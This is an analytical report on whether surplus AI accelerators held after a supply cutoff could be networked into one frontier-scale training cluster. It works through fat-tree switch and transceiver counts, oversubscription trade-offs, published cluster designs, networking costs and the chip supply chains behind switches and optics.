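# Could surplus AI accelerators be wired into one frontier-scale cluster without new networking equipment?

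## What connects the accelerators in an AI cluster

An AI training cluster is a large group of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs) that train one model together. A large model does not fit into the memory of a single accelerator, so developers split the model and its training across thousands of them. The accelerators must constantly exchange results over a network made up of network cards, switches, cables and optical transceivers.

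Suppose a cutoff prevents a state or company from getting any new accelerators or networking equipment after a certain date. The state or company already owns many accelerators, but they sit in separate clusters, each far smaller than the largest in the world. The cutoff would cap its number of chips. If it could wire those chips into one frontier-scale training system with the equipment it has, its largest training run could still grow until it used all of them. Otherwise, its largest run would stay near the size of its largest existing cluster.

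### The path of one message

The H100 was the Nvidia accelerator in the largest clusters of 2024. In a server of eight H100s, each has its own network card (NIC), which connects it to the cluster network. Data bound for an H100 in another rack leaves the accelerator's memory and crosses the server's internal wiring to this card, which sends it at 400 gigabits per second (Gbps), according to *GPU fabrics for GenAI workloads* (2023), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. If the card fails, the accelerator has no other path to accelerators outside the server, according to *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a study for the semiconductor analysts SemiAnalysis.

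The card emits an electrical signal. If the first switch is in the same rack, a copper cable can carry the signal to it. If the switch is further away, an optical transceiver, which is a plug-in module, turns the signal into light. Quinn describes the module's parts in the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). A digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the electrical signal and a laser converts it to light, which lenses and filters guide towards the fibre. Silicon tends to give off energy as heat instead of light, so manufacturers make the laser from another semiconductor, indium phosphide (InP). At the far end of the fibre, a photodetector in a second module turns the light into a faint current, an amplifier boosts it, and another DSP reads it.

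That second module sits in a switch. The switch chip at its centre looks up each packet's destination and forwards the packet to the right port. A leaf is a switch that connects directly to servers. If the destination connects to the same leaf, the leaf sends the packet straight down to it. Otherwise, the leaf passes the packet up to a spine switch one tier above, which passes it down to the destination's leaf. From there, the packet travels through one more pair of transceivers and a network card into the memory of the other H100.

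With fibre on every hop, that trip between two accelerators uses two network cards, three switches and eight transceivers, one at each end of four links. A single physical module often serves two links, so there are often fewer than eight modules.

### Copper and light

According to Quinn, an optical module draws roughly a hundred times as much power as a one-metre passive copper cable, and its digital signal processor (DSP) uses about half of that. Operators use optics anyway because copper only works over short distances at modern data rates. Successive symbols smear into one another on the wire, and a stronger signal does not help because the smearing comes from the signalling rate.

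Patel and Nishball report that passive copper works up to about 3 metres, which in practice means within a rack, while multimode optics reach about 50 metres and single-mode optics reach from 500 metres to 2 kilometres. Single-mode optics can cost 2.5 times as much as multimode. Longer links across a campus use "coherent" modules, at ten times the price or more. These limits also apply to reused equipment, so multimode modules from a dismantled cluster can connect racks in one hall but not two buildings a few hundred metres apart.

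The position of the leaf switches also affects which links need optics. Nvidia recommends a "rail-optimised" layout, which connects the eight GPUs of a server to eight different leaf switches so that a GPU can reach more distant GPUs through a single switch. Those switches may be many racks away, in which case the links to them need optics. Some operators instead put the leaf switches in the middle of the rack and use copper. Patel and Nishball estimate that this converts 25 to 33 per cent of the GPU network to copper.

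### Three networks

An accelerator in a modern cluster belongs to three networks at once, and they differ a great deal in speed.

The fastest network in an AI cluster is the scale-up network, which connects the accelerators within a server or rack. Nvidia's version is NVLink. In an H100 server, it gives each GPU 3,600 Gbps in each direction, which APNIC calculates is nine times what the GPU's network card can send out of the server. Newer designs extend NVLink across a whole rack. The one in Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* connects 72 GPUs, in 18 trays of four, through nine trays of NVLink switches. This hardware comes with the server or rack, so an actor that has complete servers or racks also has their scale-up networks.

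The back-end network, which the message above crossed, connects the servers and racks to each other. It runs on either InfiniBand, a type of network that Nvidia sells for high-performance computing, or a specialised form of Ethernet. Most of the difficulty after a cutoff comes from this network, which operators have to assemble on site from switches, cables and transceivers in quantities that depend on the size of the cluster.

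The front-end network is the ordinary data-centre network. It brings in training data from storage and handles management and outside access. In NVIDIA's 72-GPU design, every tray has four 400 Gbps cards for the back-end network and two more cards that supply 2 × 200 Gbps for storage and management, so the front-end network has a quarter of the back-end bandwidth. The gap may well be wider in newer clusters. For servers with eight B300s, a later NVIDIA accelerator, NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* specifies a back-end network at 800 Gbps and storage at no less than 40 Gbps for each server.

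The front-end network is slow, but it usually exists already and often runs between buildings. Patel and Nishball reported in 2024 that one major firm trained a model across several InfiniBand clusters connected to each other only by front-end Ethernet.

### Four ways to divide the training of a model

Whether a slow link hurts performance depends on what data must cross it, which depends on how the developer divides the work among the accelerators.

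In data parallelism, several complete copies of the model train at the same time on different data. Once per step, an operation called an all-reduce sums the copies' gradients (the corrections to the model's parameters that the step produced) and gives every copy the result, so that they all make the same update. Patel and Nishball rank data parallelism lowest in its need for communication.

But a copy of a frontier model is far too big for one accelerator. Patel and Nishball estimate that a 1.8-trillion-parameter model takes up to 10.8 terabytes, including the records that the training algorithm keeps about the parameters. At that size, one copy fills at least 135 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. APNIC assumes more memory per parameter and estimates that a 1.5-trillion-parameter model needs about 300. Developers therefore have to split each copy across accelerators as well.

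Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. One accelerator (or group) computes the first few layers and passes its output to another, which computes the next few. The gradients later travel the same route in reverse. The traffic is heavy, but each stage exchanges data only with its neighbours.

Tensor parallelism splits the work within each layer. Each accelerator does part of every matrix multiplication, and the group must combine the partial results before continuing. This takes several all-reduces per layer, so the accelerators need very high bandwidth and very low latency between them. It needs the fastest network of the four methods, and developers normally confine it to the scale-up network, which in H100 servers has meant groups of eight.

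Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different accelerators, so tokens must travel to their experts and the results must travel back. Any accelerator may need to send data to any other, a pattern called all-to-all. Patel and Nishball do not include expert parallelism in their ranking, but it probably comes just after tensor parallelism, depending on how many accelerators share one set of experts. Mixture-of-experts models also increase data-parallel traffic, because they have more parameters, and so more gradients to sum, for the same amount of computation.

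Large training runs combine these methods and match each to a network. In the usual arrangement that Patel and Nishball describe, tensor parallelism stays within the server, pipeline parallelism runs between servers connected at full bandwidth, and data parallelism runs over the slowest links, which connect different parts of the cluster.

### Fat trees, islands and oversubscription

The tiers of leaf and spine switches form a tree. In an ordinary tree, the links near the top become bottlenecks because they carry traffic from many switches below. A fat tree avoids this by having as much capacity going up from each tier as comes into it from below. If every tier meets that condition, the network is non-blocking, meaning all accelerators can send at full speed at the same time, whatever their destinations.

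A full fat tree gets expensive as a cluster grows, because each switch has a fixed number of ports and a larger cluster eventually needs another tier of switches and optics. Patel and Nishball estimated that a full fat tree for 100,000 GPUs would take four tiers, and wrote in June 2024 that nobody deployed one at that size. Operators instead built islands, which are groups of accelerators with full bandwidth within each group and less between groups.

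The oversubscription ratio measures this reduction by comparing the bandwidth entering a tier from below with the bandwidth leaving it upwards. Patel and Nishball describe a Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, with eight islands and a top tier oversubscribed 7:1. With 400 Gbps network cards, that ratio leaves each accelerator about 57 Gbps if all of them send data out of their island at once.

Data parallelism copes with slow links between islands better than one might expect because the all-reduce proceeds in stages. First, each island sums its gradients internally at full speed, leaving each accelerator with the island's total for one slice of them. Each accelerator then exchanges only its slice with its counterparts in the other islands over the slow links. Finally, the islands distribute the finished slices internally. The slow links never carry every accelerator's raw gradients, but they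 still carry data at every training step, and all accelerators wait for it. Experiments with less frequent exchanges try to relax this requirement.

### How large a frontier cluster is in late 2026

The best public figures on the size of AI data centres come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates it from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expresses their computing power in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its on-paper rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion a second.

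| Site | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | about 440,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | about 400,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | about 1.3 million Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |

IT power is the capacity for the computing hardware, without cooling. The accelerator counts are sums or estimates based on Epoch AI's figures. For Memphis, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists phases of 110,000, 110,000 and at least 220,000 processors, from the company's stock-market filing. For Abilene, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) gives 302,400 B300s, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts about 50,000 older GPUs in the first building. The total above assumes the second building has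 the same number of older GPUs. The Indiana figure is the roughest. It takes the nearly 500,000 chips that Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) gives for October 2025 and scales them up by the growth in the site's computing power since then.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80 per cent of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Another edition of Epoch AI's directory ranks Colossus 2 first by power as well as by computing, so the order at the top is not settled. More importantly, the accelerators in one data centre may not form a single cluster. Epoch AI notes that the buildings of a site "may or may not be networked together", and three companies (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor) share Colossus 2. No published figure shows a single training run on 400,000 accelerators. For this question, frontier scale is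 best treated as a range, from 100,000 accelerators, the size that the leading laboratories were racing to build in 2024, to about 400,000 of the newest kind, drawing nearly a gigawatt.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* (2026) gives a doubling time of ten months for power capacity.

The size of the network depends on the number of physical chips, since each needs a connection however fast it computes. Surplus accelerators will tend to be old, so a cluster built from them would need more connections to match the computing power of a newer one. For example, matching Colossus 2 on paper would take 1.1 million H100s, two and a half times as many accelerators as the site has, and therefore a network with two and a half times as many endpoints.

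### Three starting positions after a cutoff

What the actor lacks depends on the state in which it holds its accelerators.

(a) The actor may have whole clusters that must stay where they are, each with a working network, such as ten clusters of 40,000 accelerators. Each can serve as an island immediately, but connecting them takes free switch ports, transceivers with enough reach, and fibre. If the front-end network already links the sites, the actor can send the gradients over it without any new hardware and accept the slower speed. Linking the back-end networks directly would be better. Patel and Nishball consider it much easier to add transceivers between the switches of two buildings than to replace the front-end card in every server.

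(b) It may have servers complete with network cards, which it gathers in one place along with their old switches and cables. Distances shrink, so copper and multimode optics can serve more of the links. But each old network has only the tiers that a cluster of its own size required, so the combined cluster needs more switching per accelerator or must accept less bandwidth in the upper tiers. According to NVIDIA, newer generations of InfiniBand are backwards compatible, so InfiniBand equipment of different ages can work together.

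(c) It may have only bare accelerator boards, without network cards. Each accelerator would then need a host server and a network card before it could connect to a switch. How likely this is depends on the hardware. Many H100 servers use eight separate plug-in cards, which an owner could lose, sell or use elsewhere. Patel and Nishball say that Microsoft and OpenAI instead chose a single networking module per server. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the cards are part of the same tray as the GPUs, so anyone who has the rack almost certainly has the cards.

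A real actor would probably hold some mixture of these. In (b) and (c), moving the accelerators to one site also raises questions about power and cooling.

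## Calculating how many switches and transceivers would be missing

A network that joins several clusters usually needs more switches and transceivers per accelerator than the separate clusters do, because a larger network needs more tiers of switches. The number of extra parts depends mainly on the switches' radix (R), the number of ports on each switch, and can be calculated by hand.

### Parts per accelerator in a fat tree

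A non-blocking network can be built from two tiers of identical switches with R ports each, where leaves connect to accelerators and spines connect the leaves. *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture* (Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat, 2008) proposed fat trees of this kind for data centres. Each leaf needs as much bandwidth to the spines as to its accelerators, so half of its ports (R/2) connect to accelerators and half to spines. All R ports of a spine connect to leaves. With one link between every spine and every leaf, the network can have at most R leaves and R × R/2 = R²/2 accelerators.

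Counting ports gives the number of switches. An accelerator sending at full speed uses two ports on its leaf switch, one facing the accelerator and one facing a spine switch, and a third port on the spine, which adds up to 3/R of a switch with R ports. It also needs two links, one to the leaf and one from the leaf to the spine.

In a three-tier network, the spines use half of their ports for links up to "core" switches. Each spine therefore reaches only R/2 leaves, and those leaves and their spines form a pod of R²/4 accelerators. A core switch has one port for each pod, so the network can have up to R pods, or R³/4 accelerators. Each accelerator occupies five ports (two on a leaf, two on a spine and one on a core switch) and three links. Every further tier adds two ports and one link. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) gives the largest possible network with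 L tiers as 2(R/2)^L accelerators, which produces the limits below.

| Tiers | Largest network | Largest with 64 ports | Switches per accelerator | Links per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | R²/2 | 2,048 | 3/R | 2 |
| 3 | R³/4 | 65,536 | 5/R | 3 |
| 4 | R⁴/8 | 2,097,152 | 7/R | 4 |

Nvidia's own designs have the same ratios. For 2,048 H100s on 64-port switches, Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists 64 leaf switches, 32 spine switches and 4,096 cables, or 3/64 of a switch and two cables per GPU. For 16,384 H100s, it lists 1,280 switches in three tiers and 49,152 cables, or 5/64 of a switch and three cables per GPU.

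### Joining 32 islands of 2,048

Suppose an owner has 32 islands of 2,048 accelerators, each with its own non-blocking network of 64-port switches. Each island has 96 switches and 4,096 links, so the owner has 3,072 switches and 131,072 links in total.

Together the islands hold 65,536 accelerators, the most that three tiers of 64-port switches can serve. A non-blocking network of that size needs 5,120 switches and 196,608 links. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues), a paper from OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip makers, describes the same network as 64 pods of 1,024 accelerators with 1,024 core switches on top. The owner lacks 2,048 of the switches (40 per cent) and 65,536 of the links (a third). All the missing links run between switches, where one transceiver module usually serves two ports, so the owner also lacks 65,536 twin-port modules.

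The owner also cannot simply run fibre from one island to the next. A 2,048-accelerator island uses every port on its 96 switches, so any link to another island has to take a port from an existing connection. There are three obvious ways to do this with the old parts alone.

**The owner could connect fewer accelerators at full speed.** The owner has three ports for each accelerator, and a non-blocking network needs five. The old switches can therefore serve 60 per cent of the accelerators, or about 39,300, at full bandwidth. The other 26,200 would be left out of the cluster.

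**The owner could keep the islands whole and put a thin network above them.** If the links out of each island carry a seventh of the bandwidth inside it, a ratio Meta has used in a large cluster, each accelerator still occupies two ports on its leaf switch and one on a spine switch. It also needs a seventh of a spine port for the link out of the island and a seventh of a port on a core switch. At an oversubscription ratio of s, the total is 3 + 2/s ports per accelerator, or 23/7 (about 3.29) at 7:1. The owner has three per accelerator, so 21/23 of the accelerators can join, which is about 91 per cent, or 59,800.

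That figure assumes that the owner can fill every port, so an actual layout is a useful check. Dismantling three islands frees 288 switches. Each of the other 29 islands takes five of them as extra spines, which spreads the 2,048 links from its leaves over 37 spines and leaves at least eight free ports on each. That gives an island 296 links to the outside, slightly more than one for every seven accelerators. Together, the 29 islands have 8,584 outside links, which need 135 core switches. The layout therefore uses 280 of the 288 freed switches and connects 59,392 accelerators. Bandwidth within an island is slightly uneven, because each leaf has only 32 uplinks to spread over 37 spines. In the worst case, two leaves share only 27 spines and can exchange data at about 84 per cent of full speed.

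No ratio lets every accelerator join in this way. Even at 20:1, the design needs 3.1 ports per accelerator, so the owner would have to leave out about 3 per cent of them.

**The owner can instead reduce the bandwidth at the first tier** by breaking up the islands and attaching more accelerators to each leaf than it has uplinks for. With s accelerators per uplink, each accelerator uses one port to enter the leaf, 1/s of a port to leave it, 2/s on a spine and 1/s on a core switch. That makes 1 + 4/s ports, or (4 + s)/(sR) switches, per accelerator. At s = 2, this equals the 3/R switches per accelerator that the owner has, so a 2:1 ratio uses exactly the existing switches. It also uses exactly the existing links, since each accelerator needs 1 + 2/s, or two.

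A 64-port switch cannot split its ports exactly 2:1, and building in whole pods leaves some core ports unused, so a regular layout needs a slightly higher ratio. With 44 ports down and 20 up (2.2:1), 1,490 leaves can serve all 65,536 accelerators. The leaves are grouped into 47 pods with 20 spines each, and 640 core switches connect the pods. The total is 3,070 switches, two fewer than the owner has, and about 125,400 links.

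| Design from old parts | Accelerators joined | Group with full bandwidth | Bandwidth per accelerator outside the group when all send at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blocking | about 39,300 (60%) | all of them | 400 Gbps |
| Whole islands, 7:1 above | about 59,800 (91%) | 2,048 | about 57 Gbps |
| First tier at 2.2:1 | 65,536 (100%) | 44 on one leaf | about 180 Gbps |

The bandwidths assume 400 Gbps network cards.

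For ordinary training, whole islands look like the best use of the parts. An island of 2,048 accelerators has room for several copies of a frontier model, so the pipeline and expert traffic can stay inside the island, and only the gradients that the copies exchange have to cross the slow links. This leaves about 6,000 accelerators without switches, but they can still work within their own servers, for instance to run finished models.

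The 2.2:1 design connects everything but puts the bottleneck much closer to each accelerator. Rail-optimised wiring, which connects each GPU in a server to a different leaf switch, reduces this problem. *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a GPU can pass a message over NVLink to a neighbour in its server, which can then send it through its own leaf. This wiring expands the group with full bandwidth to 44 servers, or 352 GPUs, enough for one copy of the model if the developer places it carefully.

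### What the sums take for granted

All these figures assume that cables can span any distance needed. But the modules in a small island are likely to be the cheap, short-reach multimode kind. Patel and Nishball put the IT power of 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, which works out to nearly 100 megawatts for 65,536. They wrote in 2024 that no single building had room for a new 150-megawatt deployment and that "100k" clusters were generally spread over a campus. An owner whose buildings are much smaller than 100 megawatts would need longer-reach single-mode modules for many of the links between islands, and the old islands may not contain any.

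If the old islands connect accelerators to leaves with copper cables, a third of the switch ports have no optical module, and the copper is too short to run between distant switches. The owner then has two optical ends per accelerator, but a non-blocking three-tier network needs four between its switches. The number of accelerators the owner can join at full speed therefore falls from 39,300 to 32,768. By the same count, the 7:1 design drops to about 57,300 accelerators. The 2:1 design still has enough optical ends if the copper from each leaf can reach a third more accelerators than before.

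If all the old links are optical, the owner hardly needs to move modules between switches, because every port on the old switches already has one and none of the three designs uses more switch ports than the islands did. This helps because modules are not always interchangeable. For its 800 Gbps equipment, Cisco lists two versions of the same module, one for network cards and one with a different heat sink for switches.

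The calculations also treat every port as equally fast. Owners who collected their clusters over several years will have ports of different speeds, and a link between two ports runs at the speed of the slower one. An island with 200 Gbps cards can join a network of 400 Gbps islands and contribute its full computing power, but it would add only half as much bandwidth as the others.

Finally, the formulas give the fewest parts that could work. AMD's *Reference Cluster Design Architecture* (2025), which covers clusters of 1,024 to 8,192 GPUs, recommends 16 per cent more capacity going up from the leaf switches than coming in from the GPUs. With that margin, a network for 65,536 accelerators would take about 5,800 switches instead of 5,120. But an owner who had followed AMD's advice in each island would start with about 10 per cent more switches per accelerator and could join all the islands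 at about 1.7:1.

### Switches with more ports

Newer switches have more ports. *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*, an article by Shainer, Nvidia's head of marketing for networking, lists the company's Quantum-X800 switch with 144 ports at 800 Gbps. Two tiers of these switches can connect up to 10,368 accelerators, and three tiers can connect up to 746,496.

The shares in the worked example stay the same because R cancels out. An owner of ten full islands of 10,368 accelerators has 2,160 switches and needs 3,600 for a non-blocking network of all 103,680. The old switches can again serve 60 per cent of the accelerators, or 62,208, at full speed. They can serve about 94,700 with whole islands at 7:1, and all 103,680 at 2:1. The 2:1 split is exact here, with 96 ports down and 48 up.

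With a higher radix, the owner may not need another tier. Switches run short only when the joined network is too big for the number of tiers that the old clusters already have. Five islands of 2,048 accelerators on 144-port switches make 10,240, which still fits into two tiers, so the owner could rewire their spines into one network with practically no extra switches. The 32 islands are a hard case because each one is already as large as two tiers of its switches allow, and going from two tiers to three raises the number of switches needed by two thirds. Going from three to four raises it by only 40 per cent.

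An owner of recent equipment might avoid the extra tier by splitting each port. An 800 Gbps port has eight 100 Gbps lanes. Araujo and colleagues treat each lane as its own port, so a switch with 64 ports at 800 Gbps becomes one with 512 ports at 100 Gbps. Each network card then connects to eight separate networks, called planes, and two tiers are enough for 131,072 accelerators. The paper reports that this takes two thirds of the optics and three fifths of the switches of a three-tier network, the same ratios as in the table above.

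Assume the 32 islands, with 65,536 accelerators in total, use 800 Gbps cards and switches. Each plane needs 3/512 of a switch per accelerator, or 384 switches, so eight planes need 3,072. The owner has exactly that many, so the old switches could connect all the accelerators with no loss of bandwidth.

The fibres from each card have to fan out to eight leaves, which takes breakout cables or patch panels. These are passive parts, but the owner would need tens of thousands of them. The network cards also need a protocol that can spread one transfer over all the planes. Under the protocols that AI clusters have typically used, each transfer follows a single path and can use only one plane, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). OpenAI and its partners published the specification of a replacement for these protocols, Multipath Reliable Connection,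 in May 2026. Araujo and colleagues implemented it in four recent cards from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, but not in the ConnectX-7, the usual card in H100 servers.

H100 islands would gain less, even with suitable cards. A switch with 64 ports at 400 Gbps has 256 lanes, so two tiers could connect 32,768 accelerators, half the number in the example. The shortage of switches may therefore mostly affect older equipment, and surplus accelerators are likely to be old.

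### How published designs compare

Writing for SemiAnalysis in 2024, Patel and Nishball describe one design with 98,304 H100s in four pods of 24,576. Each pod has a non-blocking three-tier network of 64-port InfiniBand switches, and a fourth tier connects the pods with 7:1 oversubscription. By the formulas here, that takes about 8,100 switches, compared with 10,752 for a four-tier network that is non-blocking throughout. With Ethernet switches that have 128 ports at 400 Gbps, the same GPUs would need three tiers and 3,840 switches.

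Patel and Nishball count 98,304 optical transceivers at the GPU end of the links to the leaf switches, one per GPU. Servers with a single networking module instead of eight separate cards can use twin-port transceivers, so they need 49,152. Patel and Nishball estimate that a fourth tier multiplies the number of transceivers by 1.33, because it raises the links per GPU from three to four. These figures are old, but the arithmetic has not changed.

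Rack-scale systems need as many networking parts per GPU as H100 servers do. Nvidia's rack with 72 GPUs on one NVLink network still has 72 optical ports for the back-end network, one per GPU. Patel and Nishball (2024) made this point in *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* after some investors concluded from the rack's announcement that clusters would need fewer optics. Feng and colleagues count five 800 Gbps switch ports and three links per GPU for such a rack in a three-tier network, which matches the formulas.

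A more recent design, Cisco's reference architecture for racks of 72 GB300 GPUs, uses more switches than the minimum. Cisco updated it in August 2026, and it covers up to 16 racks, or 1,152 GPUs. In the version that Cisco recommends, each GPU's card connects to two planes at 400 Gbps. The back-end network uses 4,608 modules of 800 Gbps, or four per GPU, as expected from two links with a module's worth of bandwidth at each end. But it uses 82 switches, while the formula gives 54. The extra switches are all leaves. Each leaf has room for 64 GPU links at 400 Gbps, but Cisco connects only 36 so that whole racks line up with groups of leaves. An owner rebuilding this network with the fewest parts could remove more than a quarter of the switches.

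Because of that slack, real clusters may have more free ports than in the worked example, which would reduce the equipment shortfall. Small clusters probably have the most free ports, while a cluster at the maximum size for its number of switch tiers has hardly any.

Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, gives switch counts for larger clusters of the same racks in *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*. Its plans use 144-port switches with the optics built in next to the switch chip. Lambda lists 216 switches for 10,368 GPUs and 1,440 for 41,472, which are exactly 3/144 and 5/144 of a switch per GPU. For 4,608 GPUs it lists 100, while the formula gives 96.

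Lambda also estimates that a cluster of 128,000 GPUs with ordinary plug-in optics needs about 655,000 transceiver modules in its switches. That is five for each of 131,072 GPUs, so Lambda probably counted one module for every switch port in a three-tier network. Patel and colleagues describe a 144-port switch with 72 sockets for twin-port modules, and using those would halve the count. Published transceiver counts can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone, so an owner's stock and needs should both be counted in ports.

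### Applying the counts to the three starting positions

If an owner's clusters have to stay where they are, the 2.2:1 design would need many long links. About 30,000 of its links, roughly a quarter, run to the core switches, and most of those would have to run between buildings. The 7:1 design suits this owner better because only the 8,584 links from its 29 islands to the core switches, about 7 per cent of all links in the system, have to be long. If the old modules are multimode, the owner would be missing about 8,600 twin-port single-mode modules, compared with 65,536 modules for the non-blocking network.

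Larger clusters do even better on the number of switches. An owner might have ten clusters of 40,000 accelerators, each with a non-blocking three-tier network. Joining all 400,000 on 64-port switches takes a fourth tier. The old switches could then serve 71 per cent of the accelerators without blocking, or about 95 per cent if each cluster stayed non-blocking inside and the links between clusters were oversubscribed 7:1. With 128-port switches, three tiers can connect up to 524,288 accelerators, so the owner would have enough switches to join all 400,000 without blocking. The problem would be distance, because about 360,000 of the 400,000 links to the core switches would have to run between sites. These figures are probably too generous, because operators of very large clusters rarely build full fat trees and so own fewer switches than the formulas suggest.

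The worked example applies to an owner who gathers complete servers in one place, along with their switches and cables. The result then depends almost entirely on whether the hall is compact enough for the old cables to reach. If it is, the owner can use any of the three designs without new electronics.

Bare accelerator boards lack much more equipment. According to Patel and Nishball, the back-end network in Nvidia's designs always has one network card per GPU, so 65,536 bare accelerators lack 65,536 cards. They also lack the transceivers that plug into those cards and 8,192 host servers, at eight accelerators per server. Cutting bandwidth between the switches does not reduce any of these numbers, since every card sits below the first switch.

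In principle, eight accelerators in a server could share one 400 Gbps card, which would cut the number of cards needed to 8,192. Each accelerator would have 50 Gbps when all eight send at once, slightly less than in the 7:1 design. But the 7:1 design limits only traffic that leaves an island of 2,048 accelerators, while shared cards would limit all traffic that leaves the server, including the pipeline traffic between neighbouring servers. This would probably slow training a great deal.

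### A small share of the cost

The missing parts are cheap compared with the accelerators. Patel and colleagues put networking at 15 per cent of the cost of a GB300 cluster with a three-tier InfiniBand network and 18 per cent with four tiers. Transceivers make up 60 per cent of the networking cost in the three-tier case, at Nvidia's relatively high transceiver prices. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* repeats a higher estimate, that the optical links between switches and network cards account for 75 to 80 per cent of network cost, but calls it anecdotal.

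Feng and colleagues arrive at a similar share by adding up prices. They assume $40,000 for a 64-port switch at 800 Gbps, $2,000 for an optical link with its transceivers, and $3 million for a rack of 72 GPUs. At those prices, a three-tier network adds 21.9 per cent to the cost of the rack, so the network makes up 18 per cent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with 1 gigawatt of IT power, filled with GB200 racks, costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year. Its figures for servers and networks come from SemiAnalysis, so they are not an independent check. Epoch AI also counts everything in the cluster except the servers as networking, so its networking share is, if anything, too high.

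At the prices Feng and colleagues assume, the 65,536 GPUs, in 910 racks, would cost about $2.7 billion. The 2,048 switches and 65,536 links missing from the non-blocking network would cost about $213 million, or about 8 per cent as much. Without them, 40 per cent of the GPUs have to be left out of a non-blocking network.

The two percentages differ so much because a part's cost share measures what a buyer pays while the part is on sale, not how much the buyer loses without it. A cluster uses switches and accelerators in nearly fixed proportions, and extra accelerators cannot replace a switch. After a cutoff, a low price does not help an owner who cannot find a seller. The proportions can vary somewhat, as the 2.2:1 and 7:1 designs show, but an owner short of switches can connect more accelerators only with less bandwidth each. An owner short of network cards has less room to make this trade,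 and one with no cards cannot make it.

An owner that expected a cutoff could buy the missing switches and links in advance for less than a tenth of what it paid for its accelerators, if suppliers had them to sell.

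## Who makes the parts and what a cutoff would stop

The switches and transceivers in a cluster network depend on two fairly separate supply chains. Most of the chips come from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which also makes most of the world's AI accelerators. The lasers, and the modules built around them, come mainly from Chinese, American and Japanese companies. A war over Taiwan would therefore cut off different parts than a Chinese export ban would.

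### Switch chips, network cards and DSPs

Broadcom designs the Tomahawk chips at the centre of many Ethernet switches and has them made by a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, by a size in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area.

TSMC has made each main generation of the Tomahawk, from the Tomahawk 4 to the Tomahawk 6, on a newer node than the one before. The Tomahawk 4 is a 7 nm chip and the Tomahawk 5, which has twice the capacity (51.2 terabits per second, or Tbps), is a 5 nm chip, according to TechInsights' *Broadcom BCM78900 StrataXGS Tomahawk 5 Ethernet Switch TSMC N5 HPC FinFET Process*. The Tomahawk 6 doubles the capacity again and uses TSMC's 3 nm process, as Cherney reported for Reuters when Broadcom began to ship it in 2025. The Tomahawk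 Ultra, which Broadcom aims at the links between accelerators, is a 5 nm chip, according to Chang and Wang's *Broadcom launches Tomahawk Ultra AI networking chip built on TSMC's 5nm process*.

Chip designers sometimes leave the circuits that send and receive signals on an older process, because those circuits shrink less readily than the rest. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* expected this of the Tomahawk 6, but Broadcom confirmed that the whole chip is 3 nm. It has roughly twice the silicon area of its predecessor, according to Cherney.

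The Tomahawk 6 therefore competes with accelerators for wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. TSMC also makes Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerators and Google's TPUv7 on its 3 nm lines, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS reports that these lines have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025. TSMC uses its 5 nm family of processes to make the H100 and B200, as well as the Tomahawk 5 and Tomahawk Ultra.

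The evidence on the other designers is thinner and comes from the companies' general descriptions of their products. Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network card and Quantum-2 InfiniBand switch, the usual pair in H100 clusters, are 7 nm TSMC chips. Nvidia's Spectrum-4 Ethernet switch is a 4 nm TSMC chip, and the 51.2 Tbps switch chips from Cisco and Marvell are 5 nm designs. If these descriptions are right, a network for H100s needs no chips made on a process newer than 7 nm, while a network for the newest accelerators uses chips from the same process generation as the accelerators.

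Transceiver DSPs come from a similarly small group. Marvell, Broadcom and Cisco's Acacia division dominate the market and depend on advanced process nodes, according to *optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints* by Vallo, a photonics analyst at the market research firm Yole Group. A module assembled by a Chinese company will therefore usually contain a chip designed by an American company and made by a foundry, probably TSMC.

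Broadcom sells all three kinds of chip in one product range, which includes Tomahawk and Jericho switches, Thor network cards and Sian DSPs (Broadcom, 2025). Outside foundries, including TSMC, make most of its wafers, according to its *Form 10-K* for the year to November 2025. Medici List, an unofficial summary of the filing, puts TSMC's share at about 95 per cent. Broadcom keeps its own factories for specialised products such as lasers.

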